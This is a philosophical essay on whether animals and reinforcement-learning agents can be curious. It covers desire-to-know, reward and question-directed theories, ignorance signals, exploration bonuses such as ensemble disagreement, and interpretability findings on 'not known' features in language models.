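*Wondering and Epistemic Desires* describes a desire that could meet this difficulty. An animal has the desire if it is in a state that functions as a desire, represents the animal's knowing an answer to a question Q, and disposes the animal to act in ways that tend to produce this knowledge. The state needs no symbol for knowledge, because its content could come from its purpose. In David Papineau's theory, a desire's content is the effect that the desire has the biological purpose of producing. A state whose purpose is to produce knowledge would then be a desire for knowledge, just as hunger would be a desire for nutrients.

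The dispute is about whether a purpose is enough to give a state its content. If it is not, and a desire to know must explicitly represent knowing, the argument from metacognition is strong. If a purpose is enough, the argument fails, but the desire-to-know view then describes much less of what happens in a curious mind. *The Motoric Theory of Curiosity* itself grants that the function of curiosity is to acquire knowledge.

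### An agent that learns from prediction error

The Mario agent has no desire to know on the demanding reading, which requires such a desire to contain a representation of knowing. The agent represents the current image and its own actions, and it predicts what comes next, but neither these representations nor the bonus for prediction error stands for knowing or not knowing.

Haziza's less demanding principle makes it easier for the agent to count as curious. At the lamp, the agent acts as a curious animal would, pressing the button while its predictions fail and stopping once they succeed. At the coin machine, however, it never stops. Someone defending the view that the agent is curious could reply that each press answers a new question, how *this* flip lands, and that a person who wanted to know the result of every flip would also keep pressing.

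Prediction error is a poor measure of ignorance even when an agent predicts well, because the agent can be right about something without knowing it. Haziza describes someone who believes, correctly, that his lottery ticket has lost. He doesn't know it yet, so he can still be curious about the result. Now suppose that an agent gives a probability of 0.999 to the ticket's having lost. When it sees the result, its surprise is −log₂ 0.999, or about 0.0014 bits. A bonus based on prediction error is therefore close to zero, even though the agent has gone from a well-founded belief to knowledge.

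Appealing to purposes doesn't clearly help either. Evolution didn't shape this agent, so any purpose its bonus has presumably comes from its designers. Researchers usually add a bonus so that an agent will find the rewards of its task. If that purpose fixed the content of the agent's desire, the desire would be for points at least as much as for knowledge.

### Desire as the basis of reward learning

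So far the discussion has taken the notion of desire for granted. Timothy Schroeder's *Desire* (2006) distinguishes three theories of what is essential to it. One holds that desires lead to action, another that their essence is pleasure, and the third that they open us to learning from reward. Schroeder defended the third theory in *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), and again with Nomy Arpaly in *In Praise of Desire* (2014). On this theory, an organism desires P if it uses representations of P to drive reward-based learning (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Desire*, 2009).

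One motivation for the theory is an example from the philosopher Warren Quinn. Radioman turns on every radio he comes across, although he gets no pleasure from it and can give no reason for it. He doesn't seem to want the radios on, so a disposition to act is apparently not enough for desire. Likewise, if a bonus-driven agent keeps pressing a button, that doesn't by itself show that it wants anything.

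Pober (2024), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, describes the mechanism that Arpaly and Schroeder have in mind. An organism's reward system continually compares the reward it receives with the reward it expected:

learning signal = reward received − reward expected

If the system predicts a reward of 0.2 and receives 0.5, the learning signal is +0.3, and the behaviour that led to the reward becomes more likely. This signal is an error about reward, whereas a world model's prediction error is about the next observation. Arpaly and Schroeder give the example of Juan, an inexperienced dancer who steps back at the right moment and sees his partner smile. If his brain responds with a positive learning signal, Juan in some sense desired the smile, or what it signified, such as his partner's approval. The desire is a lasting feature of how his reward system is organised, so he has it even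 when he is asleep.

The theory makes it fairly easy for a machine to have desires. It implies that a creature could desire sunny days without being able to move or feel anything, as long as it could represent them and learn in the right way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that critics find this hard to accept. Schroeder replies that desire is a natural kind, so scientists have to discover what it is, as they did with water. In mammals, he identifies it with a reward system based on dopamine. No program has desires if that particular circuit is essential, but a reinforcement-learning agent could have them if what matters is the computation the circuit carries out, as Pober's description suggests.

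Pober disagrees with Arpaly and Schroeder about when a desire is present. In one example, Marge has never eaten frog legs and expects to hate them, but she tries some and loves them. On Arpaly and Schroeder's theory, she desired frog legs, or something about their taste, all along, because they produced a reward when she got them. Pober thinks she acquired the desire by eating them, because a desire has to explain why someone tries to get a thing, and a reward that arrives afterwards can't explain that. He therefore identifies desires with the reward system's expectation of reward. He describes an experiment in which monkeys learned to press a lever for apple juice when a light blinked. At first their dopamine systems responded to the juice, but after training they responded to the light, before the monkeys pressed the lever.

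An agent that has never opened a box, but would earn a bonus for opening one, is in Marge's position. On the original theory, it can already have the relevant desire, but on Pober's version it doesn't have that desire until it has learned from experience to expect a bonus when it sees a closed box.

### What each bonus would make an agent desire

If an agent can have desires in this sense, we can identify what it desires by looking for what all the occasions on which it earns the bonus have in common. With a prediction-error bonus, the common feature is that the agent's prediction failed. With a count bonus, it is that the agent met something new, and with a bonus for information gain, it is something like the agent having learned.

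Even this reading is generous, because the reward theory requires a representation of P to produce the reward, and in a prediction-error agent the size of the error is the reward. Pober stresses that received reward doesn't represent anything. The best candidate for a representation of failure is therefore the earlier step that compares the prediction with the observation. In Barto's terms, this step may be outside the "agent", in which case the desire would belong to the whole system.

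Even if we accept the reading, wanting one's prediction to fail is very different from wanting to know. Suppose the room also has a switch that stops the agent's world model from learning. If the frozen model always predicts that the lamp will stay dark, it will be wrong at every third press for as long as the agent keeps pressing. A prediction-error agent would therefore earn more reward at the lamp with the switch on, whereas someone who wanted to know the lamp's rule would leave the switch off.

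A desire for new things fails a similar test. An agent with a count bonus would get more reward if it pressed a switch that erased its counts, because everything in the room would count as new again. It also gets a bonus for looking at the ball a second time, even though there is nothing left to find out. The bonus is useful because new things often teach the agent something. But a person who orders an unfamiliar dish because she is tired of the old ones may not want to find out anything about it.

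"I have learned" is much closer to what Haziza requires, and an agent that wanted this would have no use for the switch that stops learning. But existing measures of information gain don't quite have that content. VIME's bonus depends on how far the agent's beliefs move, whether or not they move towards the truth. Suppose that the ball is red, but someone has left a note on the box saying it is blue, and the agent's probability for blue rises from 0.5 to 0.9. Its information gain is 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5), or about 0.53 bits, so it is rewarded for being misled. On the reward theory, this agent wants its beliefs to change. It would want knowledge only if its reward depended on a representation of having got something right.

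The agent would also have to want to know something in particular. Haziza defines curiosity about a question, but this agent gets the same reward for a bit of information about the ball as for a bit about anything else. It would get more reward if it forgot the colour every night and opened the box again every morning. A person who wants to come to know the colour has no such reason to forget it, because her desire is satisfied once she knows.

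Arpaly and Schroeder's theory suggests how a general desire can lead to a particular one. They distinguish *realizer* desires, which are for an instance of something a person wants intrinsically, from desires for a mere means to it. Someone who wants to be tolerant may want not to shout at a noisy passer-by, because keeping quiet would be a case of tolerance. An agent that intrinsically desired to learn could similarly have a realizer desire to learn the colour of the ball. Learning the colour is a case of learning, so this desire is not the merely instrumental kind that Haziza's definition excludes. But the agent would have to represent opening the box as a way of learning the colour before it opened it. VIME calculates its bonus only after the box is open. An agent that estimates in advance how much it would learn from each action has at least part of what such a desire needs.

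## Curiosity as an attitude towards a question

An agent that opened the box in order to learn the ball's colour would have to represent learning, which is a lot to expect of a rat or a program. The question view requires less of the agent, because it takes the content of a visitor's curiosity to be just the question "What colour is the ball?" That content does not include her own knowledge, even if gaining knowledge ends her curiosity.

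### Thirst and H₂O

In *Curiosity was framed*, Whitcomb (2010) starts from the philosopher Jonathan Kvanvig's version of the argument from metacognition, which appeals to small children and animals that lack the concepts of knowledge and true belief. Whitcomb thinks this argument is hasty. Aristotle had no concept of H₂O, but when he was thirsty he desired H₂O, because he wanted water and water is H₂O. Perhaps a curious child desires knowledge in the same way, under some other description.

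But Whitcomb doubts that the child needs any description of it. It seems possible to be curious without any concept of the state that would satisfy curiosity, whether that state is knowledge, true belief or justified belief. Philosophers normally think that desires have propositions as their contents, and that those propositions include a concept of what would satisfy the desire. Thirst, for example, is a desire that one drink water. So either curiosity is not a desire, or some desires have a different sort of content. Whitcomb chooses the second option, because curiosity motivates people and can be satisfied, like other desires. He concludes that its content is a question.

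Whitcomb also argues from speech. People express beliefs by asserting what they believe. They express curiosity by asking questions, so the content of their curiosity is probably a question too. Whitcomb takes being curious about a chair, or about the mind in general, to mean having questions about it. Similarly, the content of a belief about a chair is a proposition, not the chair itself.

### Three versions of the view

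Friedman (2014), in *Question-Directed Attitudes*, groups curiosity with wondering, inquiring, investigating and suspending judgment as *interrogative attitudes*. These all presuppose ignorance in some sense, and coming to know, or something similar, resolves them.

She does not rest her case on grammar, for two reasons. We say that people are curious about dogs as well as about why dogs wag their tails. We also say that someone has beliefs about who robbed the bank, even though the contents of those beliefs are propositions. She therefore examines other possible contents for the interrogative attitudes and argues that they all fail.

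Her view explains how one person's curiosity relates to another's. Suppose one visitor is curious about which rule the lamp follows, and another is curious about whether it lights at every third press. Learning the rule would satisfy both. Learning only that the lamp does *not* light at every third press would satisfy only the second visitor.

Carruthers (2018), in *Basic questions*, follows Whitcomb and Friedman but goes further, arguing that questioning is a basic type of attitude that exists before language, is widespread among animals, and does not develop out of other attitudes. He uses this attitude to explain curiosity, spoken questions, and some kinds of exploratory search.

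*The Motoric Theory of Curiosity* illustrates the idea with a female chimpanzee who hears the second-ranking male threaten the top male. Her brain represents two outcomes, one for each winner, but neither representation becomes strong enough to count as a prediction. She then forms a desire-like attitude with the content *who will win*, and looks up to watch. If the top male had threatened an adolescent, she would have predicted the winner at once and lost interest. Carruthers argues that in such cases, the chimpanzee's ignorance can cause her curiosity without her representing that she is ignorant.

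The three philosophers disagree about what kind of attitude curiosity is. Whitcomb considers it a desire with an unusual content that only knowledge satisfies. Carruthers treats questioning as an attitude of its own kind. Friedman focuses mainly on what the interrogative attitudes share rather than what distinguishes curiosity from the others.

### Answered or not

According to *The Motoric Theory of Curiosity*, the question view has trouble explaining why curiosity fades gradually, because a simple question seems to be either answered or unanswered. If a young rat in a new maze had the question "What is near here?", sniffing the first corner would answer it, but the rat keeps exploring and only slowly loses interest.

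One reply is that people often mean something narrower than what they say. If two friends are looking for lunch and one asks what is nearby, each restaurant the other mentions brings them closer to a full answer, but a church doesn't. Similarly, the rat's question might be which landmarks it needs to know to find its way around. *The Motoric Theory of Curiosity* objects that a rat, let alone a bee, is unlikely to represent anything so complicated.

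A simpler reply uses the idea of a partial answer, from the logic of questions. Whitcomb and Millson (2023), in *Inquiring Attitudes and Erotetic Logic*, define a partial answer as one that rules out some, but not all, of the possible answers. If the lamp could follow any of eight equally likely rules, "It follows one of these four" is a partial answer, and it reduces a visitor's uncertainty from 3 bits to 2 without changing her question.

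The question about the ball has only two possible answers, so it has no partial ones. But suppose the visitor glimpses something reddish through a crack in the lid, and her probability for red rises from 0.5 to 0.9. Her uncertainty falls from 1 bit to about 0.47 bits, and her curiosity could weaken with it. Curiosity can vary in strength while the question remains unanswered, just as people can be more or less confident in a proposition that is either true or false.

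This explains why the rat's interest fades, but not why the rat stops exploring long before it knows everything about the maze. The rat's needs, rather than the content of its question, may determine how much knowledge is enough.

### The concepts a question needs

Insects can represent particular places and times, but *The Motoric Theory of Curiosity* points out that this doesn't show they have the general concepts WHERE and WHEN. A pigeon that is curious about when food will arrive seems to need the concept WHEN, and perhaps FOOD as well. So the question view may require less of an animal than a desire to know would, but it still seems to require some concepts.

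If a question is a set of possible answers, a pigeon may not need WHEN. It could represent food arriving now and food arriving later as two possibilities, just as the chimpanzee represents two possible winners. But this works only if the animal already has some answers in mind, and a rat sniffing an object unlike anything it has met before may have none.

Friedman also describes another way to model questions, in which "Who walks?" is like a proposition with a gap in it, "*x* walks". A rat could have a question of this kind without representing any answers. But something in the rat would have to determine whether a place, a time or a kind of thing belongs in the gap, and that would do much the same job as the concepts WHERE, WHEN and WHAT. The question view can do without either these concepts or a list of answers, but it is hard to see how it could do without both.

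### Weighing curiosity against fear

Someone who sees a grizzly bear approaching may be both curious about what it will do and afraid of it. Many psychologists think that we weigh such motives on a common scale called *valence*, the degree to which something seems good or bad. A slice of cake seems good, and the bear's approach seems bad. *The Motoric Theory of Curiosity* asks what it could mean for the question "What will the bear do?" to seem good. The person could instead estimate how rewarding getting an answer would be, but then she would be thinking about her own future learning, which the view of curiosity as an attitude towards a question was supposed to avoid.

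A better reply is that the valence belongs to actions. Staying to watch can seem attractive, and so can running away, without the question itself seeming good or bad. *The Motoric Theory of Curiosity* allows supporters of the question view this reply, but argues that the question is then unnecessary, since the attraction of investigating and the reward of learning explain the behaviour by themselves. It calls the further claim that an exploring animal is implicitly asking what is around it "a mere gloss".

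Whether that is fair depends on whether the question affects what the creature does. If two creatures faced the same possibilities but acted differently because they had different questions about them, their questions would help explain what they did.

### Curiosity about what one already knows

On Haziza's definition, nobody can be curious about what they already know. Whitcomb thinks they can be, but that they shouldn't be. He sometimes checks his alarm clock five or more times before going to sleep, long after he knows it is working. He believes he is really curious, and not just looking for reassurance. But he thinks something has gone wrong, as it has when someone keeps eating after getting enough nourishment.

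In *Curiosity and Mental Search*, Smith (2025) argues against what she calls the *Ignorance Norm*, the rule that one shouldn't be curious about a question whose answer one already knows. She discusses Friedman's example of Emma, who put her keys in her tennis bag but spends twenty minutes wondering where they are. Emma eventually remembers without receiving any new information, so it seems she knew all along.

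Some defenders of the norm say that Emma breaks it but is blameless, because she reasonably believes that she doesn't know where her keys are. Smith replies that people who are trying to remember something often know that they know it. In experiments in the 1960s, the psychologist J. T. Hart found that when people couldn't recall an answer, their feelings about whether they knew it were fairly reliable. Those who felt strongly that they knew it were three times more likely to pick it out in a later multiple-choice test. Smith argues that curiosity helps people search their memories for such answers, so it is working as it should. Archer also rejects the norm in *Wondering about What You Know*, arguing that wondering and similar attitudes do more than take people from ignorance to knowledge.

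Whitcomb and Millson show how the logic of questions leads to an even stricter rule, though they don't endorse it. Under this rule, it is irrational to wonder about a question if what you know entails an answer. Suppose a visitor knows that the lamp lights at every third press and wonders whether it will light at the hundredth. Her knowledge entails that it won't, since 100 is not a multiple of 3. But it would be odd to call her irrational for wondering before she has done the division. Whitcomb and Millson stress that applying such a rule means evaluating people's states of mind without blaming them. Even so, the examples of the lamp and the lost keys suggest that curiosity is out of place only when the answer is readily available, not whenever a person has it in memory or could deduce it.

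The ignorance norm may suit an intention to answer a question better than it suits curiosity. *Intentions and Inquiry* (2025) argues that this intention, rather than curiosity or wonder, is the state of mind central to inquiry, and defends reformulated ignorance norms.

An ideal planner that chose actions by expected information gain would follow even the strict rule without effort. It would expect 0 bits from the hundredth press, because perfect updating means it already knows everything it could deduce. It also wouldn't need the kind of curiosity that helps Emma find her keys.

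### Does the agent have the question, or only its designer?

The Mario agent has nothing that corresponds to a question before the outcome, because its world model makes a single prediction and doesn't represent alternatives. Other world models assign probabilities, and might give red and blue 0.5 each before the agent opens the box. But an agent with such a model earns its bonus for surprise only after opening the box, so beforehand it represents the possible answers but has no motivation directed at them.

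A planner that estimates expected information gain needs a set of hypotheses before it acts. For the box, the set is {the ball is red, the ball is blue}, which is also the set that models the question "What colour is the ball?" The planner opens the box because it estimates that seeing the ball will decide between these hypotheses. Among bonus-driven agents, it seems the strongest candidate for having a question.

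A sceptic can reply that only the designer has the question. She wrote the list of hypotheses, which the program represents only as two numbers that add up to 1. It would run the same way if she had labelled them "heads" and "tails". She also decides what the agent can be uncertain about. If the hypotheses concern only whether the coin is biased, an agent that knows the coin is fair gains no information from another flip. If she adds hypotheses about how the next flip will land, every flip yields 1 bit of information, and the agent may never leave the coin machine.

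Yet the way the hypotheses divide the possibilities can affect what the agent does. Suppose the ball may be heavy or light as well as red or blue, and all four combinations are equally likely. The agent can either look through a window, which shows the colour, or put the box on a scale, which shows the weight. If it is trying to decide between red and blue, it expects 1 bit from the window and 0 from the scale, and the reverse if it is trying to decide between heavy and light. The four possibilities are the same in both cases and only the question differs, so here the question is more than a way of describing the agent's behaviour.

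The sceptic's points about the designer are also weaker than they look. The number for red goes up when the agent's camera detects a red ball, whatever the designer labelled that number, which is a reason to say it stands for red. And a rat, like the agent, did not choose which questions it can have, because its brain determines them.

A dialogue by Whitcomb and Millson suggests another test. A man called Authades wonders who wrote the *Republic* but refuses to wonder who wrote the *Meno*, though he knows that the same person wrote both. They think this is irrational, because an answer to either question would answer the other. If the room had a second sealed box, and the agent knew that the two balls were the same colour, the planner would expect 1 bit from either box and, once it had opened one, 0 from the other. An agent that counts visits to each box would still earn its full bonus for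 looking in the second. Unlike that agent, the planner treats the two questions as connected.

It is therefore reasonable to say that the planner itself has the question, at least in this simple case, but it is less clear that it has the right attitude towards the question. The planner chooses the box by explicitly calculating how much its own uncertainty will fall, whereas the chimpanzee's ignorance could cause curiosity without being represented. Of all these agents, the planner comes closest both to having a question and to having a goal about its own knowledge.

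The case is also harder to make for larger agents such as VIME, whose hypotheses correspond to something like "How does this environment work?" rather than a question about the ball.

### Language models that ask questions

A language model can write "What colour is the ball?" without any special training. But even people can ask questions without being curious. Drucker imagines a supporter at a political rally who asks whether this isn't the greatest president in the country's history. The supporter doesn't really have that question. For Drucker, an underlying attitude, such as curiosity or wondering, makes asking sincere, and the words alone don't show that the attitude is there.

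Dai and colleagues' bonus for improbable solutions requires no such attitude. A bonus for asking informative questions is a more interesting case. A tutoring model, for example, might have to find out which of four topics a pupil has not understood: fractions, decimals, percentages or ratios. During training, a second program gives each topic a probability of 0.25, so its uncertainty is 2 bits. The tutor earns a bonus equal to the fall in this uncertainty after the pupil replies. Asking "Do you enjoy maths?" leaves the probabilities unchanged and earns 0. A test problem that the pupil would get wrong only if the weak topic were fractions or ratios halves the number of possible topics and earns 1 bit. Over many conversations, the tutor learns to ask questions like the second.

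A language model that learned to ask questions through reward could still be curious, because children may learn to ask questions in a similar way. In an example from *The Motoric Theory of Curiosity*, an adult reading a story to a child asks what the little bear will do next and then turns the page. The answer satisfies the child's curiosity, so the child learns that asking such questions is useful. On the question view, the child already has a questioning attitude and is learning to put it into words. A language model learns the words first, from human-written text, and the bonus then makes some of its questions more frequent. Neither step shows whether the model ever acquires the attitude.

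In the tutoring example, the four hypotheses belong to the second program, which developers could remove after training. The tutor's fluent questions would look the same whether it had formed its own representation of what the pupil might not understand or had learned only that certain questions tend to earn a bonus.

Researchers could test whether the tutor is curious or following a fixed routine by giving it the answer. If its instructions already state that the pupil's weak topic is ratios, a tutor that was curious about the weak topic should stop asking, whereas one with a fixed routine would probably continue. Researchers could also tell it that two pupils have the same weakness, then see whether an answer about one stops it from asking about the other. A questionnaire on which the model describes itself as curious would be weaker evidence, since it was trained on many such descriptions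 by people.

A model could also pass these tests by imitating when sensible people stop asking, so passing them would not prove that it is curious. On the question view, a curious model must have an internal state that represents the possible answers before it asks, changes when it learns which is true, and motivates it to ask. If researchers found such a state and could alter what the model asked by changing how the state divided the possibilities, they would have much better evidence of curiosity than the model's questions alone provide.

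## Whether an uncertainty estimate is awareness of ignorance

A planner that gives red and blue a probability of 0.5 each doesn't know the colour of the ball, and that uncertainty affects what it does. A person in the same position can usually also tell that she doesn't know. Philosophers disagree about whether a curious creature needs this further ability, and about how little would count as having it.

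### Four grades

A visitor's ignorance of the ball's colour could matter to her in four increasingly demanding ways:

- *Being ignorant.* She doesn't know the colour. This is true even if she has never noticed the box.
- *Acting because of ignorance.* She reaches for the lid, and she wouldn't have done so if she had known the colour. Nothing in her mind has to stand for her not knowing.
- *Carrying an ignorance signal.* Some state inside her varies with whether she knows the colour, and it guides what she does next.
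- *Representing herself as ignorant.* She thinks "I don't know what colour the ball is", which requires some idea of herself and some idea of knowing.

Unlike ignorance that merely causes action, an ignorance signal can be wrong. A driver whose fuel gauge is stuck on "empty" will stop for petrol with a full tank. Likewise, a visitor with a faulty ignorance signal might keep opening a box whose contents she knows. Perhaps a faulty signal is also why Whitcomb checks an alarm clock he already knows is working.

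A signal can also be about ignorance without representing it *as* ignorance. Carruthers and Williams (2019), in *Comparative Metacognition*, give the example of someone who sees a dark shape in a forest and thinks "That might be dangerous". The shape is a bear, so she is thinking about a bear, but she isn't thinking of it as a bear.

### Monkeys that skip a question

In a common experiment, a macaque judges which of two lines is longer. A right answer earns a reward and a wrong one brings a wait. The monkey can also choose a symbol that skips to the next trial, and most macaques choose it more often as the lines become harder to tell apart. Some psychologists conclude that the monkeys are aware of their own uncertainty.

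Carruthers and Williams think that the monkeys are only estimating a risk. When the lines are nearly equal, either answer could well lead to a wait, so skipping looks better. Results from capuchin monkeys fit this explanation. They did not use the skip symbol well when a guess had a 50% chance of success, but they began to use it in a version with six options, where guessing worked less than 20% of the time.

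People who do the same task say they skip because they feel uncertain, but people readily give such explanations afterwards whether or not awareness of uncertainty caused their behaviour. Carruthers and Williams also describe an experiment in which adults' performance on the skipping task had almost no correlation with their performance on a task where they rated their confidence in their answers. Autistic adults did as well as the others at skipping but worse at rating their confidence. If skipping relied on the same self-monitoring as the ratings, people who did well at one should also have done well at the other.

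Carruthers and Williams also reject the common argument that a process is metacognitive if it controls another. Attention controls perception, but nobody thinks that attention is about perception. Proust (2019) defends a less demanding standard, under which an animal has "procedural" metacognition if it reliably monitors its progress towards an informational goal, such as remembering something, even if it does not represent its mental states as mental states. Both sides can agree that macaques don't think "I am uncertain", but they disagree about whether anything in the macaque is about its own performance, or only about the likely reward.

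### A signal that grows when recognition fails

In *The Contents and Causes of Curiosity* (2024), Carruthers argues that the metacognitive view of curiosity is partly right, even though cats and rats have no conception of minds. He had earlier held that ignorance can cause curiosity without the animal representing its ignorance. He now thinks that a curious animal's brain carries an ignorance signal.

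Carruthers builds on a standard model of how brains recognise things. Suppose a cat hears and then sees a new mechanical toy. Groups of neurons called *accumulators* each stand for one thing the toy might be, such as a mouse, a ball or paper on a string. Each group's activity builds up as evidence for its option comes in, and the groups suppress one another. The first to reach a threshold determines whether the cat pounces, pats or chases. Carruthers adds another accumulator, for *not known*, which builds up to the extent that the others don't. If it reaches the threshold first, the cat investigates by watching the toy, approaching cautiously and patting it.

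The extra accumulator explains why curiosity can start so quickly. If curiosity began only after every other accumulator had failed, the brain would have to wait for some time limit before counting them as failed. *The Motoric Theory of Curiosity* reports that psychologists have already used a similar model for a task in which people decide as fast as they can whether a string of letters is a word. An accumulator for "not a word", which grows as recognition fails, fits people's performance well.

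Carruthers argues that this activity represents ignorance, rather than merely resulting from it, because it carries the information that something is unknown, and this information explains why the mechanism is useful and persists. He calls the result *model-free* metacognition because the animal needs no model of its own mind, however simple. The signal has only one function and doesn't contribute to self-awareness.

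The *not known* signal is not enough for curiosity by itself. In another of Carruthers's examples, which Nagel discusses, a walker in a park notices an animal moving in a tree and does not recognise it. If she cares about wildlife, she goes closer to look. Someone without that interest might have the same signal and walk on.

### The envelope on the hall table

Nagel's best-known objection to this account concerns a sealed envelope that its owner has promised not to open. Three days after it arrived, the envelope looks the same as it did on the first day. She recognises it and finds nothing about it unexpected, yet her curiosity about the contents keeps growing.

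Carruthers could reply that the competing accumulators stand for the possible contents. None of "a bill", "an invitation" and "a love letter" wins, so the *not known* signal grows even though the envelope itself is easy to recognise. This seems a fair extension of his theory, but it changes the mechanism a good deal. The cat's accumulators compete because the toy provides evidence for several of them. The envelope on the hall table provides no new evidence, so the owner's memory or imagination has to supply the options and keep them in competition. The reply also doesn't explain why her curiosity increases when her ignorance stays the same.

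Nagel also thinks the account makes curiosity too passive. After 24 hours without food, rats that came back to cages with fresh bedding explored the bedding before eating food in plain view. It isn't obvious that anything in the bedding had to violate their expectations before they would explore it. It also isn't clear how reviving innate or familiar routines would lead an octopus to tow a plastic toy across the water's surface.

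The appeal to existing interests also looks weak in some cases. Nagel cites an experiment in which people waited for four minutes in a room with trick pens. Pens with red stickers always gave an electric shock, pens with green stickers never did, and pens with yellow stickers might do either. On average, people clicked 4.16 yellow pens, 1.69 green ones and 1.03 red ones. A long-standing interest in pens would be a strange explanation for this. Nagel suggests that people were attracted by something they could easily learn.

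A further objection is that if curiosity is a response to competition between options, a confident mistake ends the competition and turns off the signal just as knowledge does. A cat that wrongly takes the toy for a mouse will stop investigating and pounce. Nagel argues that a mechanism that only made animals decisive would be of doubtful use to them. Carruthers can answer that sniffing and looking usually lead to the truth, as Nagel grants. The toy case still shows that the signal tracks whether the cat has settled on an answer, which is not quite the same as whether it knows the answer.

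### Awareness without interest

İlhan Inan's account of human curiosity sets a higher standard than Carruthers's. Inan holds that awareness of ignorance is a kind of second-order knowledge. He points out that if you name something you are curious about now, it is hard, perhaps impossible, to deny that awareness of your ignorance caused your curiosity.

This is weaker evidence than it seems. Anyone who has to name an example must first reflect on what she doesn't know, so the exercise can only produce cases that involve awareness. Carruthers and Williams's point about how people explain why they skip a trial also applies here.

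Inan allows that curiosity may not always require awareness of ignorance. He imagines a caveman without language who has lost his axe. The caveman can represent the axe and locations, so he can form something like *the location of Axe*. Not knowing where the axe is may irritate him enough to make him search, even though he never reflects on his ignorance. Inan says that some may prefer to call this "proto-curiosity", and that animals and infants may have it too.

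Inan also denies that awareness of ignorance always means knowing that one doesn't know whether some proposition is true. Someone who reads the headline "the head of UEFA under investigation" (UEFA runs European football) may realise that she doesn't know who "the head of UEFA" is. She is then aware of not knowing whom a phrase refers to, rather than whether a sentence is true. If she doesn't care about the politics of sport, she can be fully aware of this ignorance without being curious. Even the most demanding grade of awareness is therefore not enough for curiosity, which also requires what Inan calls interest.

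### Five models and a box

Prediction error is a poor ignorance signal because the coin machine keeps it high for ever. Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, designed a bonus for environments with this kind of randomness. In place of one world model, the agent has several, and it earns a bonus where they disagree:

1. The models start with different random settings.
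2. All of them learn from the agent's experience.
3. Each model predicts what the agent would observe after a given action.
4. The bonus is the variance of these predictions, that is, their average squared distance from the average prediction.

Suppose there are five models. Each gives a probability that the ball is red or that the next flip will land heads.

| What the models predict | Their five probabilities | Average | Variance |
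|---|---|---|---|
| Red, before the agent has seen inside any box | 0.9, 0.2, 0.7, 0.1, 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.092 |
| Red, after they have learned that the ball is red | 0.98, 0.99, 0.97, 0.99, 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.00006 |
| Heads, before the first flip | 0.3, 0.8, 0.4, 0.9, 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.052 |
| Heads, after a thousand flips | 0.50, 0.51, 0.49, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00004 |

Before the agent has any experience, the models' guesses depend on their random starting points, so the models disagree about both the box and the coin. After a thousand flips, they still can't predict the next one, but they agree about the odds. The squared prediction error stays at about 0.25 per flip, while the disagreement almost vanishes. *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (2020) describes an agent, *Plan2Explore*, that relies on the same effect by comparing each model's average expectation. If each model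 instead picked heads or tails at random, they would go on disagreeing about the coin.

This separation can be measured in bits. The average prediction for the unopened box is 0.5, which amounts to 1 bit of uncertainty. The five models' individual predictions have an average uncertainty of about 0.70 bits. The remaining 0.30 bits come from disagreement between the models, and this is the expected information gain if the five models are the hypotheses and all are equally likely. For the well-tested coin, both figures are about 1 bit, so the difference is close to 0. *Variational Dynamic for Self-Supervised Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) likewise notes that disagreement can serve as a Bayesian measure of a model's uncertainty, but the ensemble in its comparison needed 26.47 million parameters, about ten times as many as a single model of the environment.

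The bonus doesn't depend on what happens after the action, so the agent can estimate it before acting. Pathak and colleagues used this to adjust the policy directly, without reinforcement learning, and trained a real robot to interact with objects from scratch. Plan2Explore trains its exploration policy on imagined sequences of actions inside a world model, so it can learn to head for places where its models would disagree before it has visited them.

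By Carruthers's standard, ensemble disagreement plausibly counts as an ignorance signal. It varies with what the agent has yet to learn, and designers use it for that reason. It can also be wrong. If every note the agent has ever seen on a box was accurate, all five models will predict blue when a false note says "blue", and their agreement will indicate knowledge that the agent doesn't have. But in some agents, the signal only shapes the policy during training. If researchers could then delete the ensemble without changing what the agent does next, the trained agent would only have habits that the signal had produced. An agent that compares the expected disagreement of each action before choosing still uses the signal to make its choice.

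Models can agree about a kind of case while the agent remains ignorant about a particular one, a problem that resembles Nagel's envelope. Suppose the agent has opened thousands of sealed boxes and found a red ball in half of them. All five models now predict a 0.5 chance of a red ball in the next box, so the agent gets no bonus for opening it. The agent doesn't know what is in this box and could find out by looking, but it treats the box just like the coin machine.

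### Probabilities and self-models

A Bayesian planner can avoid this mistake if its hypotheses concern the ball in this specific box. Its *posterior*, the probabilities it assigns after taking the evidence into account, stays at 0.5 for red and 0.5 for blue however many other boxes it has opened. Its expected information gain from looking is therefore 1 bit.

Even so, the probabilities are about the ball. They describe two ways the world might be, and a system can have them without any state about its own ignorance. *The Motoric Theory of Curiosity* notes a similar dispute about animals. Some researchers take the uncertainty behind curiosity to be metacognitive, while others think it consists only of estimates of how likely things are. But the planner has an ignorance signal, because it chooses actions by expected information gain, which is about the state of its own beliefs and not just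 about the ball.

The title of a 2018 paper by Haber, Mrowca and colleagues, *Learning to Play with Intrinsically-Motivated, Self-Aware Agents*, calls its agents self-aware, which may suggest that they rank higher still. As Nagel explains, such an agent has a world model and a *self-model* that tracks the kinds of situation in which the world model fails. The agent then chooses sequences of actions that it expects the world model to get wrong, which pushes the world model to improve.

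Haber and colleagues' agent has a model of its own errors, but this doesn't amount to the thought "I don't know". The self-model predicts the failures of another part of the same system, and failure is not the same as ignorance. After a thousand coin flips, a good self-model correctly predicts that the world model will have an error of about 0.25 on the next one. It predicts the same error for a sealed box when the world model gives red a probability of 0.5, so the self-model gives an agent that simply seeks out errors no reason to prefer the box. Forecasting errors also doesn't require any idea of oneself. If researchers connected the self-model to another robot's world model, it could learn to forecast that robot's failures in the same way.

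### Signals of not knowing in language models

A language model can produce the sentence "I don't know" whether or not anything inside it corresponds to those words, so its internal activity is more useful evidence. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) found patterns of activity that differ between names a model can recall facts about and names it can't, including names of people and films. When they strengthened the pattern for unfamiliar names, the model refused to answer questions about familiar subjects. Strengthening the pattern for familiar names made it invent facts about unfamiliar subjects. We should expect these results if the signal can guide what the model does even when the signal is wrong.

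*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) describes a related mechanism that researchers at the AI company Anthropic found in one of its models, Claude 3.5 Haiku. By default, a group of internal features pushes the model towards saying that it can't answer. A familiar name activates other features that suppress this tendency. The model therefore says which sport Michael Jordan plays but declines to answer for "Michael Batkin", a name the researchers made up. When they interfered with these features, the model named a sport for Batkin too.

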